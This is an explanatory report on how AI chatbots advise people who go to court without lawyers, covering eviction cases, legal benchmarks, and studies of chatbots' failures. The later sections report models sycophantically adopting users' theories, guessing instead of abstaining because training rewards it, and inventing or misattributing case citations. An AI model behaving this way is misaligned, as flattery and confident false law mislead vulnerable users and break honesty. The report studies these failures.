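# Oversight of AI Systems That Give Legal Advice to People Without Lawyers

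## People who face legal problems without a lawyer

A self-represented litigant is a person who takes part in a court case without a lawyer. US courts also use the Latin phrase "pro se." Most are in civil cases, which are non-criminal disputes over matters like rent, debts, wages and child custody. Many now ask an AI chatbot what to do. It can explain a court paper, suggest a defense and draft a reply within a minute, often for free. But it can be wrong, and US states generally allow only licensed lawyers to give this kind of help. Oversight of AI legal advice means the rules and checks that regulators, courts and AI companies use to try to preserve the benefits of this help while limiting its harms.

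In a 2026 survey by the legal software company Clio, nearly one in four US adults had used AI to answer a legal question, and 46 percent said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer (Davies, 2026, *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*).

### How many people have no lawyer

About 75 percent of the 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one party without a lawyer. That estimate, which appears in Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* and is widely repeated, comes from a National Center for State Courts (2015) study of 925,344 cases that ended between July 2012 and June 2013 in ten urban counties. In 76 percent of them, at least one side, usually the defendant, had no lawyer. The sample left out family cases and covered about 5 percent of the national caseload. There is still no full national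 count, partly because courts would have to customize their case management systems to produce one (SRLN, *How Many SRLs?*, 2019).

The figure counts cases, so it doesn't show which side lacked a lawyer. Newer data from Colorado, in the Colorado Judicial Branch's *Cases and Parties without Attorney Representation in Civil Cases* (2026), covers each side separately for cases filed between July 2025 and June 2026. In county courts outside Denver, 17 percent of the parties who brought a case had no lawyer, compared with 96 percent of the parties they sued. These courts mostly hear debt collection cases, along with evictions, restraining orders and name changes. In family cases the two sides were nearly equal, with no lawyer for 76 percent of the people who filed and 74 percent of those who responded.

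Cost is much of the reason people go without a lawyer. Three-quarters of the judgments in the 2015 national study were for less than $5,200, so even a defendant who could afford a lawyer would often spend more on the defense than the case was worth. The Legal Services Corporation (2022), the nonprofit through which Congress funds civil legal aid, points out that people accused of a crime get a lawyer if they cannot pay for one, but people at risk of losing a home or their wages generally have no such right. Its survey of about 5,000 adults, *The Justice Gap* (2022), found that 46 percent of those who had not sought legal help for a problem gave cost as a reason.

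Low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92 percent of the civil legal problems that substantially affected them, and legal aid offices turned away half of the eligible problems that people brought to them. Both numbers come from the Legal Services Corporation's *Low-Income Americans Face Immense Justice Gap*. Markovich (2026), in *When technology & regulation clash*, applied the 92 percent figure to all Americans with a legal problem, which the survey behind it does not support.

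Evictions in Los Angeles County are the best-documented example. Landlords filed some 47,000 eviction cases there in 2023, according to Stanford's Rhode Center, which studies the legal profession. Engstrom, Hagan and colleagues (2025) worked with the court to analyze about 150,000 filings for *A Blueprint for Expanding Access to Justice*. In 2023, nearly 92 percent of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14 percent of tenants. More than half of the tenants never filed an answer, a defendant's formal response to a lawsuit. About a third of the cases ended in a default judgment, which a court enters when the defendant does not respond in time. The researchers also found that the court's own websites made up less than 0.3 percent of Google results for legal help searches, according to LawNext's *Stanford and L.A. Superior Court Unveil Blueprint for Court Modernization* (2025).

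Public funding can substantially raise the share of people who have a lawyer. San Francisco guarantees tenants a lawyer in eviction cases, and 45 percent of them have one. In neighboring San Mateo County, which has no guarantee, 4 percent do, according to *Evictions in the Nine-County Bay Area* (2025), a study by the region's housing finance agency, BAHFA. More than nine in ten landlords in both places have lawyers.

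### Information, advice and the licensing rule

Legal information describes the law or a procedure in general terms, such as "A California tenant who receives eviction papers in person has ten court days to answer." Legal advice applies the law to one person's facts and recommends an action: "You got the papers on Monday, March 2, so file your answer by March 16, and say in it that the landlord never gave you a notice."

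Court employees may explain the procedure, describe the options and help a person fill in a form with facts the person supplies. They must not recommend a strategy, because the court has to stay neutral. In *Lessons from the Field*, in a volume edited by Engstrom and Engstrom (2025), a Los Angeles judge describes this practice and recalls that many judges in the late 1990s thought even this much help was improper. By 2019, California's court self-help centers were serving more than a million people a year.

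Rules on the unauthorized practice of law (UPL) bar people without a license from doing work that the law reserves for licensed lawyers. A neighbor who charges tenants $100 to tell them which defenses to raise is a typical offender. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes two such statutes in Illinois. One, from the mid-1800s, bars unlicensed persons from practicing law, and the other, from 1917, bars corporations from providing legal services to customers. Legislators wrote both with people in mind, and courts have not yet settled how such rules apply to chatbots.

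The usual defense of these rules is that bad legal help hurts people who cannot judge its quality. David Engstrom, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the Los Angeles study, accepts this. But he told Law360 that licensing can also become "a mechanism for propping up the earnings of that profession" (*ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*, 2026).

The chatbots run on language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict the next word. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and give useful answers. This training does not guarantee that an answer matches the current law of the user's city. OregonLawHelp's *Can I Use ChatGPT in My Court Case?* warns people who represent themselves that AI can get things wrong even when it sounds confident. Many systems also use retrieval, meaning they look up documents and answer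 from those, so their answers can be only as good as the documents.

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, answers questions on any subject. The makers of a purpose-built legal tool limit it, often to one area of law or one court, and can choose which documents it draws on and which questions the user must answer first. For example, the Alaska Court System has been developing an assistant only for people handling a dead relative's estate (Marcus, *The new public defender*). The two kinds have begun to merge. Courtroom5, a company that serves self-represented litigants, says it put a free app for civil cases inside the business version of ChatGPT in September 2026 (Ebron, 2026, *Courtroom5 Launches ChatGPT Enterprise Plugin to Help People Facing Court*).

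### What a lawyer owes a client

Lawyers usually have to pass a bar exam and a character review before they may take clients. Exam knowledge is perhaps the smallest difference between lawyers and AI systems now, since OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a bar exam in 2023. The duties that come with a license are harder to copy. A lawyer owes the client loyalty, and so cannot represent both a tenant and the landlord in the same case. The lawyer must also keep the client's secrets, and privilege generally prevents the other side from obtaining their conversations. If the lawyer carelessly misses a deadline, the client can sue, and insurance often covers the claim, though most US states do not require lawyers to carry it. The state can also suspend the lawyer or revoke the license.

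People who use a chatbot for legal advice may have none of the protections that a lawyer's clients have. Bar authorities cannot disbar a language model, and AI companies typically warn customers not to rely entirely on their products for legal advice.

Lawyers also ask questions, a part of the job that clients hardly notice. Davies gives the example of a business owner who wants to cancel a supply contract over a late shipment. A chatbot might point to the right paragraph of the contract, but a lawyer would also ask what the owner told the supplier on learning of the delay, which the owner may never think to mention.

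In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) treat turning a messy story into a legal question as a separate skill, and collect evidence that laypeople struggle with it. In one experiment, lay participants and trained lawyers drafted claims from the same facts on a mock court website. Retired judges, who did not know who had written each claim, rated the lay claims lower overall, though they rated some lay drafts above some of the lawyers' drafts. Federal judges and clerks also reported filings that left out important facts or buried them in a long narrative, and people do the same when they describe their problems to a chatbot.

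### From the notice to the judgment

Suppose a tenant in a one-bedroom apartment in the city of Los Angeles is $1,500 behind on rent. The first paper she gets is a three-day notice to pay or leave, which is only a warning from the landlord, though it looks like an eviction. No lawsuit exists yet, she has nothing to file in court, and she should not move out, according to Los Angeles City Council District 4's *Renters Rights & Protections*. She also has a strong local defense that an answer based on state law alone would miss. Los Angeles does not let landlords evict over a rent debt smaller than one month's "fair market rent," which was $2,328 for a one-bedroom apartment in July 2026.

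The landlord sues anyway, and someone hands the tenant a summons and a complaint. She has ten court days to file an answer, not counting weekends and court holidays. California Courts' *What do these papers mean?* explains that if the papers had been given to someone else at her home and a copy mailed, she would have had ten calendar days plus ten court days from the mailing.

That night she tells a chatbot that she has "eviction papers" and asks whether she has to leave. She doesn't mention which papers they are, when and how she received them, which city she lives in or how much she owes, and a useful reply depends on all of these.

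Outdated web pages can also mislead tenants. California doubled the deadline for answering an eviction lawsuit from five court days to ten for cases filed from January 1, 2025, but Disability Rights California's *How to Answer an Eviction Lawsuit* still gives five. The mistake is harmless to a tenant who asks on the first day, and may even lead her to file sooner, but a tenant who asks on the seventh court day could think she has already lost when she still has three court days to file.

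If the chatbot's advice is correct, she fills in the answer form, raises the rent-debt rule as a defense and files on time. The landlord must then ask for a trial date, and either side can request a jury, according to California Courts' *What happens if your tenant files a response*. At one downtown courthouse, she may first go to a settlement conference, which temporary judges have run under a pilot program since March 2026, according to the Mayor's Fund for Los Angeles' *Thousands of Angelenos Facing Eviction Now Have a Free Lifeline Before Trial*. Otherwise the case goes to trial and judgment.

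If the tenant files nothing, the landlord can ask for a default judgment, and the judge can decide the case without hearing from her. The sheriff then gives her five days to move out, and the landlord may be able to collect back rent from her paycheck or bank account.

The tenant might not have needed the chatbot, because the city offers free lawyers to tenants in covered areas whose household income is under 80 percent of the area median. They must apply within 30 days of getting the court papers and must not already be in default. A tenant who remembers only the 30-day deadline and misses the ten-day one can lose both the case and the free lawyer.

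### Where oversight can act, and against what alternative

Before a tenant facing eviction asks an AI system for advice, lawmakers and regulators can decide whether a company may offer it and on what conditions. During the conversation, the company can have a lawyer review the answers, or refer her to legal aid when a deadline is close. Once she files, the judge can require accurate citations and penalize false ones, and court staff can check the landlord's papers too, which the Los Angeles court is testing AI to do. After she loses the apartment, she can try to get compensation from the company.

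Controls that apply after the advice is given miss many people. A tenant who moves out because a chatbot gave her the wrong deadline never files anything, so rules about court filings can't protect her. She may also never learn that the advice was wrong, in which case she won't sue.

How strict oversight should be depends on what people would do without the chatbot. Many would do nothing, as the Los Angeles default figures suggest. In San Mateo County, tenants who filed a response had better outcomes than those who did not take part, according to Stanford Law School's *Evictions on the Rise*. Tenants with stronger cases are probably more likely to respond, so the comparison overstates the effect of filing. Still, failing to respond so often ends in default that filing even a mediocre answer is likely to be an improvement.

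Other users have access to legal help, or will later. Los Angeles enacted a right to a lawyer in eviction cases in April 2025 but is phasing it in over five to seven years, according to *All about the eviction RTC in the City of Los Angeles* (NCCRC, 2026), published by a coalition that campaigns for such rights. In June 2026, *City attorney has left $177M tenant aid contract unsigned for months* (Wagner, 2026) reported that money for rent relief and eviction defense was held up. In Britain, *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* (Hilborne, 2026) found that some users already have a lawyer and use a chatbot to check the lawyer's work.

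Using AI in place of a lawyer can turn out well or badly. Lynn White, who was behind on payments for a mobile home in Long Beach, California, lost an eviction trial despite an attorney's help. White then handled the appeal alone with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, got the eviction overturned and avoided more than $70,000 in penalties and overdue rent. Marcus describes the attorney as court-appointed, while Futurism's *Pro Se Can You See* says White left a local tenant advocacy network, so some free help seems to have been available. Graciela Dela Torre, in Illinois, wanted to reopen a settled disability insurance claim, but Dela Torre's lawyer said the signed release ruled this out. According to the insurer, which is now suing OpenAI, Dela Torre did not accept that and turned to ChatGPT.

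## How well chatbots answer a layperson's legal question

Chatbots answer clearly stated legal questions fairly well. They do worse on the questions people without lawyers ask, which often omit or bury important facts. Chatbots often answer these questions without asking for the missing facts.

### What people ask

The best record of the legal questions people really ask chatbots comes from Britain. The law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026 for JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. Of these, 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the past two years, and 233 of them (16 percent) had asked a chatbot about it. Among people with a dispute, 26 percent of those aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot, compared with 10 percent of those aged 55 to 64. The researchers invited the chatbot users to share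 their conversations, and 77 did.

People asked about faulty goods, tenancy deposits, evictions, dismissals and debts. Many wanted to know their rights. Others asked the chatbot to make a complaint letter they had written more forceful or friendlier. One person was dealing with a bailiff over council tax on a former home and wanted a script for the phone call. Another pasted in an email from their lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language."

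Because people chose what to share, the 77 conversations may not be typical. The researchers also haven't assessed whether the chatbots' replies were correct. Rewriting a letter takes little legal knowledge, and language models are good at it. Telling someone whether to sue is harder, because the answer depends on facts the chatbot may not have.

### What legal tests measure

Researchers usually measure a model's legal skill with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with an answer key or scoring guide. LegalBench covers tasks such as spotting the legal issue in a set of facts, and LEXam takes its questions from 340 law exams. The facts in one LEXam question are a single sentence about an expert who values a property in Lucerne at a client's request. The model must pick out which statements about their contract do not apply.

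Lou and Shin argue that in every legal benchmark they know of, someone with legal training has already put the facts in order, removed the irrelevant ones and made the stage of the case clear. Scores on such questions show roughly the best a model can do, which Lou and Shin call the upper bound. Self-represented litigants need to know the lower bound, meaning how well the model does when they describe the problem themselves.

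They also warn that the gap could widen. If developers keep training models to do well on tidy questions, the people who gain most will be those whose lawyers can write tidy questions. They have no measurements over time to support this prediction. Other researchers have since begun to write the kind of test they call for. *InsufficiencyBench* (2026), by Vincent, Calloway and colleagues, turns 58 complete legal questions into 144 versions that each lack something the answer depends on.

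Another weakness of exams is that a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*. A multiple-choice exam gives full marks for that answer, but a user who asks a follow-up question may get a reply that rests on the same mistake.

Some newer tests are closer to real legal work. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for law firms, publishes a Legal Agent Benchmark in which models must produce finished legal documents. Vals AI (2026), a company that tests models, runs the benchmark on tasks that Harvey keeps private. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that the best model in Vals AI's October 2026 evaluation fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks. Results vary widely by model, and in the November 19 version,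 Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, passed 4 percent.

These scores are a poor guide to how well a chatbot would help a tenant. Most of the tasks are much harder than a tenant's questions. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes 120 tasks in areas that include corporate mergers, capital markets, tax and bankruptcy, and a model fails a task if it misses any checklist item. A model could fail most of them and still explain correctly how to respond to an eviction lawsuit. But the tasks are easier in one way, because each specifies what the model must produce, while a tenant may not know that she has to file anything.

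### Where a lay question goes wrong

Chatbots can have trouble with long stories. Lou and Shin cite a 2024 experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which models used information at the beginning or end of a long text well, but used information in the middle much less well. A tenant might start with the broken heater, end with the landlord's insults, and mention the date of the summons in the middle, where a model could miss it. Newer models are probably better at this.

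If the fact is missing entirely, a model may assume it without saying so. A test question in *Thomson* (2026) describes a goat that injured two farmhands but omits who owned the goat and which state's law applies, both of which are needed to determine who must pay. Training models to reason usually raises their exam scores, but *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025), which Lou and Shin also cite, found that it made them 24 percent worse, on average, at holding back when a question had no good answer.

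Users' questions can also rest on false beliefs. A tenant who asks "How many days do I have to move out after a three-day notice?" assumes that the notice requires them to move out, which it does not in California. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, when she joined the majority. A model that gives reasons for the dissent is plainly wrong, but a model that just declines to discuss the case also leaves the user with the false belief.

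In an example from the same paper, a tenant's landlord won't repair the heat, and the bad answer gives a general 30-day deadline for a housing claim, though the tenant never said where they live. Even when the location is known, a chatbot may leave out the deadline, because people tend to ask whether the landlord's conduct is legal, not how long they have to respond. It could explain a tenant's defenses perfectly without mentioning that the tenant has three days left to file.

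In a small experiment, Lou and Shin tested how much messy questions lower a model's score. They gave 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam to three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. In one version, they added a typing error every two, three or four words, so that "legal" might become "lgal" or "lehal." In another, they put 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before the question and the same number after it. In a third, they scattered the scenery sentences among the sentences of the question. The models generally got fewer answers right, though more typos did not always lower the score. The ranking of the three models also changed.

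This is weak evidence about current chatbots. All three models are small and old, and with only 100 questions, a difference of a few points can be due to chance. Real users also rarely misspell every second word or describe a landscape in the middle of a legal question. Lou and Shin chose scenery because it is easy to ignore, and they expect irrelevant details from the dispute itself to cause more errors. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it. They also didn't test the effect of missing facts, which are probably the bigger problem now.

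### One eviction question, with and without the key fact

Suppose the Los Angeles tenant from the previous section writes: "On Monday, July 13, 2026, someone handed me a summons and an eviction complaint. I rent a one-bedroom in the city of Los Angeles and owe $1,500 in rent. Do I have to leave?"

A good reply can be short. The tenant does not have to leave now. She has ten court days, until Monday, July 27, to file an answer, and she should raise the city's rule against evictions over less than one month's fair market rent.

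If she instead writes "I got eviction papers on July 13" and leaves the rest unchanged, the chatbot can no longer determine which papers she has or how they reached her.

| What she may have | What it means | Deadline to file an answer |
|---|---|---|
| A three-day notice | No lawsuit yet | None yet |
| A summons and complaint, handed to her on July 13 | The landlord has sued | July 27 |
| A summons and complaint, left with a roommate and mailed on July 13 | The landlord has sued | August 6 |

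If a chatbot assumes that a user has received only a notice, it will tell her that she has nothing to file, and she could lose by default if she has been sued. Mistaking a notice for a lawsuit is less harmful, because she would try to file an answer and probably learn at the courthouse that there is no case.

To answer safely, the chatbot would ask what the top page is called, whether it shows a court's name and a case number, and who received the papers, how and on what date. She may close the chat before replying, so the answer should also include a provisional deadline, telling her to plan to file by July 27 at the latest if the top page says "Summons." Even that could be too late if the papers had been sitting with a roommate for two weeks, so the chatbot still needs the dates.

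Asking more questions can lower a model's score on *PLawBench* (2026), a test of how models handle consultations with the public. The scoring rules deduct three to six points if questions about the user's feelings or safety crowd out the facts that decide the case.

### Whether chatbots ask for missing facts

*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) first measured how much laypeople leave out. Sixteen undergraduates, half of them law students, read about real Chinese court cases for two minutes each. They then wrote from memory to a legal assistant, as if they were the person suing. The students without legal training included 68 percent of the facts that decided the cases, compared with 87 percent for the law students, whose messages were about as long.

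The researchers gave the incomplete messages to three models, GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. Only 4 to 7 percent of the replies said outright that the user had not given enough information. Another 27 to 35 percent explained how the answer would depend on the missing fact, which can be just as useful. About 60 to 68 percent did neither. In one case, a neighbor had taken 500 bundles of a farmer's cornstalks days after the two signed a document to settle an earlier quarrel. Kimi-K2.5 told the farmer "you can absolutely sue her" without asking whether the document had given the neighbor the cornstalks.

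The team then tested ten models, including the newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on incomplete versions of 432 cases. This time the instructions required the model to ask a question. Claude Opus 5 did best, but in about a quarter of the cases it asked no useful question in two tries.

The models also had to predict how the court had ruled on each claim. The researchers scored the predictions' agreement with the real judgments on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 when it answered right away, 0.52 when it could first question a simulated client, and 0.65 when it had all the facts from the start. Questioning the client therefore closed about 40 percent of the gap between answering right away and having all the facts. When the model asked irrelevant questions that failed to bring out the key facts, its score fell to 0.39, lower than when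 it asked none.

These results are relevant to Lou and Shin's worry about a widening gap. Claude Opus 5 came first both with and without the missing facts, so better models help people who leave out facts. But missing facts hurt the stronger models' performance at least as much as the weaker models', and if anything slightly more. The evidence is limited because the cases come from Chinese law, an AI system wrote most of the messages and played the clients, and predicting a judgment is only part of giving advice.

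A second test, *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), turned 461 Chinese and US court cases into simulated clients who believe their own side of the story. Each of 26 models could question the client for up to ten turns before writing a memo on the case. GPT-5.5 scored highest for legal analysis, with 0.56 out of 1. It covered 58 percent of the follow-up questions that legal experts had listed for each case, while Claude Opus 4.7 covered 36 percent. Stronger models have come out since. The US cases all came from federal courts, which hear few evictions.

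Models also did worse with clients who deferred to them or gave short, reluctant answers than with cooperative ones. Clients who argued back got results much closer to those of cooperative clients. The weaker results are a problem for frightened or embarrassed people, who may most need a chatbot to draw the facts out of them.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or confirm what they hope is true. It can be hard to spot in legal advice because the model may support the user's theory with real law. In one *DLawBench* case, an employee treated unpaid performance pay as a wage violation. Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95 percent of the relevant facts and made no unsupported claims. But it adopted the employee's theory in its memo without first checking whether a contract or company policy had promised the money, and the memo scored zero on the legal issues.

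When a memo has the right facts but keeps the client's interpretation of them, Zhang and colleagues treat this as a sign of sycophancy. Weak legal analysis could also produce such a memo, and the scores don't fully separate the two causes.

Stronger evidence comes from outside law. According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more than other people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. Sycophantic replies also made users trust the models more, so users who get the most flattering answers may be the least likely to check them.

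Some people in the British study seemed to want this kind of agreement. One described a possible medical negligence claim and asked whether the chatbot shared their view of it. Others said they felt "lost and powerless" and looked for reassurance. JUSTICE points to evidence that training chatbots to be friendly and validating makes them more likely to make mistakes and reinforce false beliefs. If so, a person who asks for comfort and legal help in the same conversation may get worse legal help. Someone would need to check the replies in the shared conversations to find out. Clients want reassurance from lawyers too, but a good lawyer will still tell a client when a signed release ends the case, as Graciela Dela Torre's lawyer did.

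### Different answers for different people

A chatbot may also give two people different advice on the same facts. Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, described a Czech divorce to four models and asked how the parents should divide their time with the children. The parents were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. The researchers then added a problem with one parent, such as heavy drinking or violence toward the other.

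Claude Haiku 4.5 gave Adam an average of 27 percent of the time with the children when he was the violent parent, but gave Eve 68 percent when she was. With the neutral labels, the figures were 29 and 30 percent, which suggests that the names made the difference. But Gemini 2.5 Flash gave Adam and Eve nearly equal shares, 23 and 24 percent. Haiku's result is strange enough that part of it may be a mix-up over which parent's share the model was reporting.

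Gender does not explain every gap in the study. In a scenario where one parent moved the children to Prague without the other's consent, the four models together gave Eve far more time than Adam, but they also gave Parent2 more than Parent1. In both versions, the favored parent was the one who had taken parental leave, which may have affected the models' answers. The researchers ran no significance tests and call their results preliminary. If the bias is real, a father could give up on custody because a chatbot told him he had little chance.

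The evidence about language is only indirect. Lou and Shin cite a 2023 study, *PromptRobust*, in which small changes such as typos and grammatical errors cut models' performance on a range of tasks by roughly 20 to 33 percent. People writing in a second language tend to make more of these errors, though current models probably handle them better than those tested.

### Whom people trust

Users are more likely to catch a bad answer if they doubt it. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 288 people in the UK, using ChatGPT-4o's and lawyers' answers to 18 legal questions. In the first, people rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer. Those who didn't know the source gave ChatGPT's answers 7.2 on average and the lawyers' answers 6.7. The difference was similar but smaller in a second experiment. People who knew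 the source rated the two about equally.

In the third experiment, people had to judge which answers came from a lawyer. They were right about 59 percent of the time, only a little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

One question came from a tenant whose landlord had agreed to a dog and later threatened eviction under a "no pets" clause. ChatGPT wrote that the spoken agreement could count if the tenant had evidence of it, named two statutes and suggested contacting a housing charity. The lawyer asked whether the lease required changes to be in writing, which could decide the case because the UK Supreme Court has upheld such clauses. But the lawyer's answer was longer and never told the tenant what to do next, so someone might understandably prefer ChatGPT's answer, even though it missed the more important legal point.

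The researchers did not check which answers were correct, so the ratings do not show that people preferred worse advice. The lawyers also had to fit their advice into a paragraph, which they rarely do for real clients.

Most people who ask a chatbot seem to use other sources too. In the British survey, only 6 percent of chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. They used an average of 3.7 sources of help, including family, search engines and government websites, compared with 1.9 for people who had not used a chatbot. Chatbot users were less likely than non-users to have asked a solicitor (34 percent against 45 percent), but somewhat more likely to have contacted an advice helpline or Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice.

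## Invented citations and misstated law

Chatbots sometimes support an answer with a court case that does not exist. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal judge in Manhattan penalized two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Wholly invented cases are probably getting rarer, but chatbots also misquote real cases, misstate what the courts decided and cite law that no longer applies. These errors are harder to notice.

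### How a model invents a case

US case citations follow a fixed format. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)." The names are the two sides in the case. The decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter's second series, and the relevant passage is on page 767. The parentheses give the court and the year.

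A language model writes a citation piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. This process doesn't check whether the case appears in the cited volume. Suppose a tenant asks for a case holding that a landlord can't evict someone for complaining about a broken heater. The model has learned from many citations that two names come first, then a volume, a reporter and a page, and that the court and year should fit the reporter. If many documents in its training data cite one real case for this point, the correct name and numbers are also the most likely ones, and the model reproduces them. If the case is obscure or doesn't exist, the model can still easily predict the format but not the details, so it fills in names and numbers that look right.

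The result can mix real parts. Liu and colleagues describe a citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" at 995 F.2d 348. A real decision is published there, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

A model could instead reply that it knows of no such case, which is usually better in court than giving a wrong citation. Models often don't do this, partly because training and testing reward guessing, according to work by Kalai and colleagues cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026). On an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, a student who always guesses scores higher than one who leaves blanks, and the same is true of models.

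Demir measured this tendency with passages from court opinions that cite an earlier case. Each passage was missing the earlier case's holding (its ruling on a legal question), and the model had to pick the right holding from a list or answer that none fit. For 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, no holding on the list was right, but six language models still picked one 38 to 86 percent of the time. When the right holding was on the list, they answered "none" less than 8 percent of the time. Most of the six are small models, and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so the strongest chatbots would probably do better.

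### What search fixes

With retrieval, the model can copy a citation from a real opinion the system has looked up, instead of producing one from memory. This should prevent most invented cases, as long as the system runs a search and the model keeps to the results.

The search may still miss the case that matters. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* points out that finding the right authority remains difficult when the answer depends on particular facts and exceptions. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) adds that legal AI systems tend to favor frequently cited cases over the ones that fit best. If the search finds nothing suitable, the model may use the closest result, much as the models in Demir's test did. Even when the search finds the right case, the model can cite it for something the court never held, an error researchers call misgrounding.

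Expensive professional tools have the same problem. In April 2026, in *U.S. v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal database Westlaw, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). Demir describes an October 2026 case in which a person who had written several filings admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

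### Four kinds of error

The simplest check is to look up the citation and see whether it leads to a real case. Anyone can do this for free on CourtListener, a database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. This check reliably catches only one of the four errors below. The first three examples come from court filings that Liu and colleagues collected.

| Error | Example | Does a link check catch it? |
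|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" | Yes |
| The quotation is false | A plaintiff in Colorado quoted a sentence that does not appear in the Supreme Court's *Chambers v. NASCO* | No |
| The case is real but does not support the point | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about defamation that is not in the opinion | No |
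| The law is out of date or belongs elsewhere | A California tenant relies on the old five-day deadline, or on a Los Angeles rule in a city that has no such rule | No |

To catch even the first error, the user has to compare the names, because the false "Grand Jury Subpoenas" citation leads to a real page. A user who checks only that the citation leads to a page would accept it.

A false quotation is fairly easy to catch by searching the text of the opinion. To find out whether a case supports a point, someone has to read it carefully. To check whether law is out of date, lawyers use a citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned or weakened a decision. Hicks notes that commercial citators come with paid subscriptions, though Free Law Project is building a free one. A citator also won't show a tenant in California that a valid decision from Ohio does not bind a California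 court.

Errors that are harder to detect are now common. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed in February 2026 that AI errors often appear as false quotes or misstatements of law.

The stage of the case determines which error does the most harm. A California tenant answers an eviction lawsuit on a form and usually does not need to cite cases, so an invented case is unlikely to hurt her at that stage, but she could lose the apartment if she is given the wrong deadline. Invented cases become a serious danger when she has to write a motion or an appeal.

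Models may be more reliable on statutes than on cases. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law school graduate checked what older models, including GPT-4o and o3, wrote about the law in their exam answers. About 67 percent of their mentions of precedents were false, compared with 15 percent of their mentions of statutes. This advantage may not extend to the local rules that many tenants depend on, such as an American city's rent ordinance, because they are less widely quoted than Japan's national codes.

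### Measured error rates

The first widely cited figures come from a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues, who asked chatbots questions about federal court cases. Lou and Shin give the error rates as 58 percent for GPT-4 and 88 percent for Llama 2. In one task, the model received a case's citation and had to state its main holding. The researchers marked these answers by asking each question twice and checking whether the answers agreed, which misses any mistake a model makes both times. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the answers by hand. The original method had passed 115 of them, but only 42 were right.

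Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial legal research tools that use retrieval, some of which vendors had advertised as hallucination-free. According to Demir, the tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries. These hallucinations included answers that got the law wrong or cited a real source that did not support them, although *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) presents the range as a rate of false citations. LLRX warns that the tools tested appear to be older versions. The researchers asked different questions in the two studies, so the gap between 58 percent and 17 to 33 percent does not measure how much search helps.

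Liu and colleagues have the best data on how the rate of false citations has changed over time. They took real filings in which AI had produced false citations, worked out prompts that could have led to them, and gave the same 92 prompts to eight models. Each model had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so self-represented people were likely to have used it. They checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25 percent of those from GPT-3.5 were false, compared with 1.2 percent from the best version of GPT-4o, released in mid-2024. The rate rose to 6.6 percent with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The cause of the increase is unclear. Newer models cite less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did, but GPT-4o cited the least famous cases and had the lowest rate.

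These rates cover only cases that don't exist and case names that don't match the citation. A real case that the model misdescribed counted as correct, so the full error rate was higher. But the prompts came from filings that had already gone wrong, so they may be harder than average.

OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.1, but nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for the best models of late 2026, or compared them with and without search. The indirect evidence on invented cases is encouraging. Stanford researchers found that the newest models almost never cite works that don't exist, according to Gubailovsky's Russian-language article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. That study was not specific to law, and it also found that sycophancy had grown worse. Hicks describes tests that the legal AI company Harvey ran on AI-written briefs,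 in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points that their client had no need to give up.

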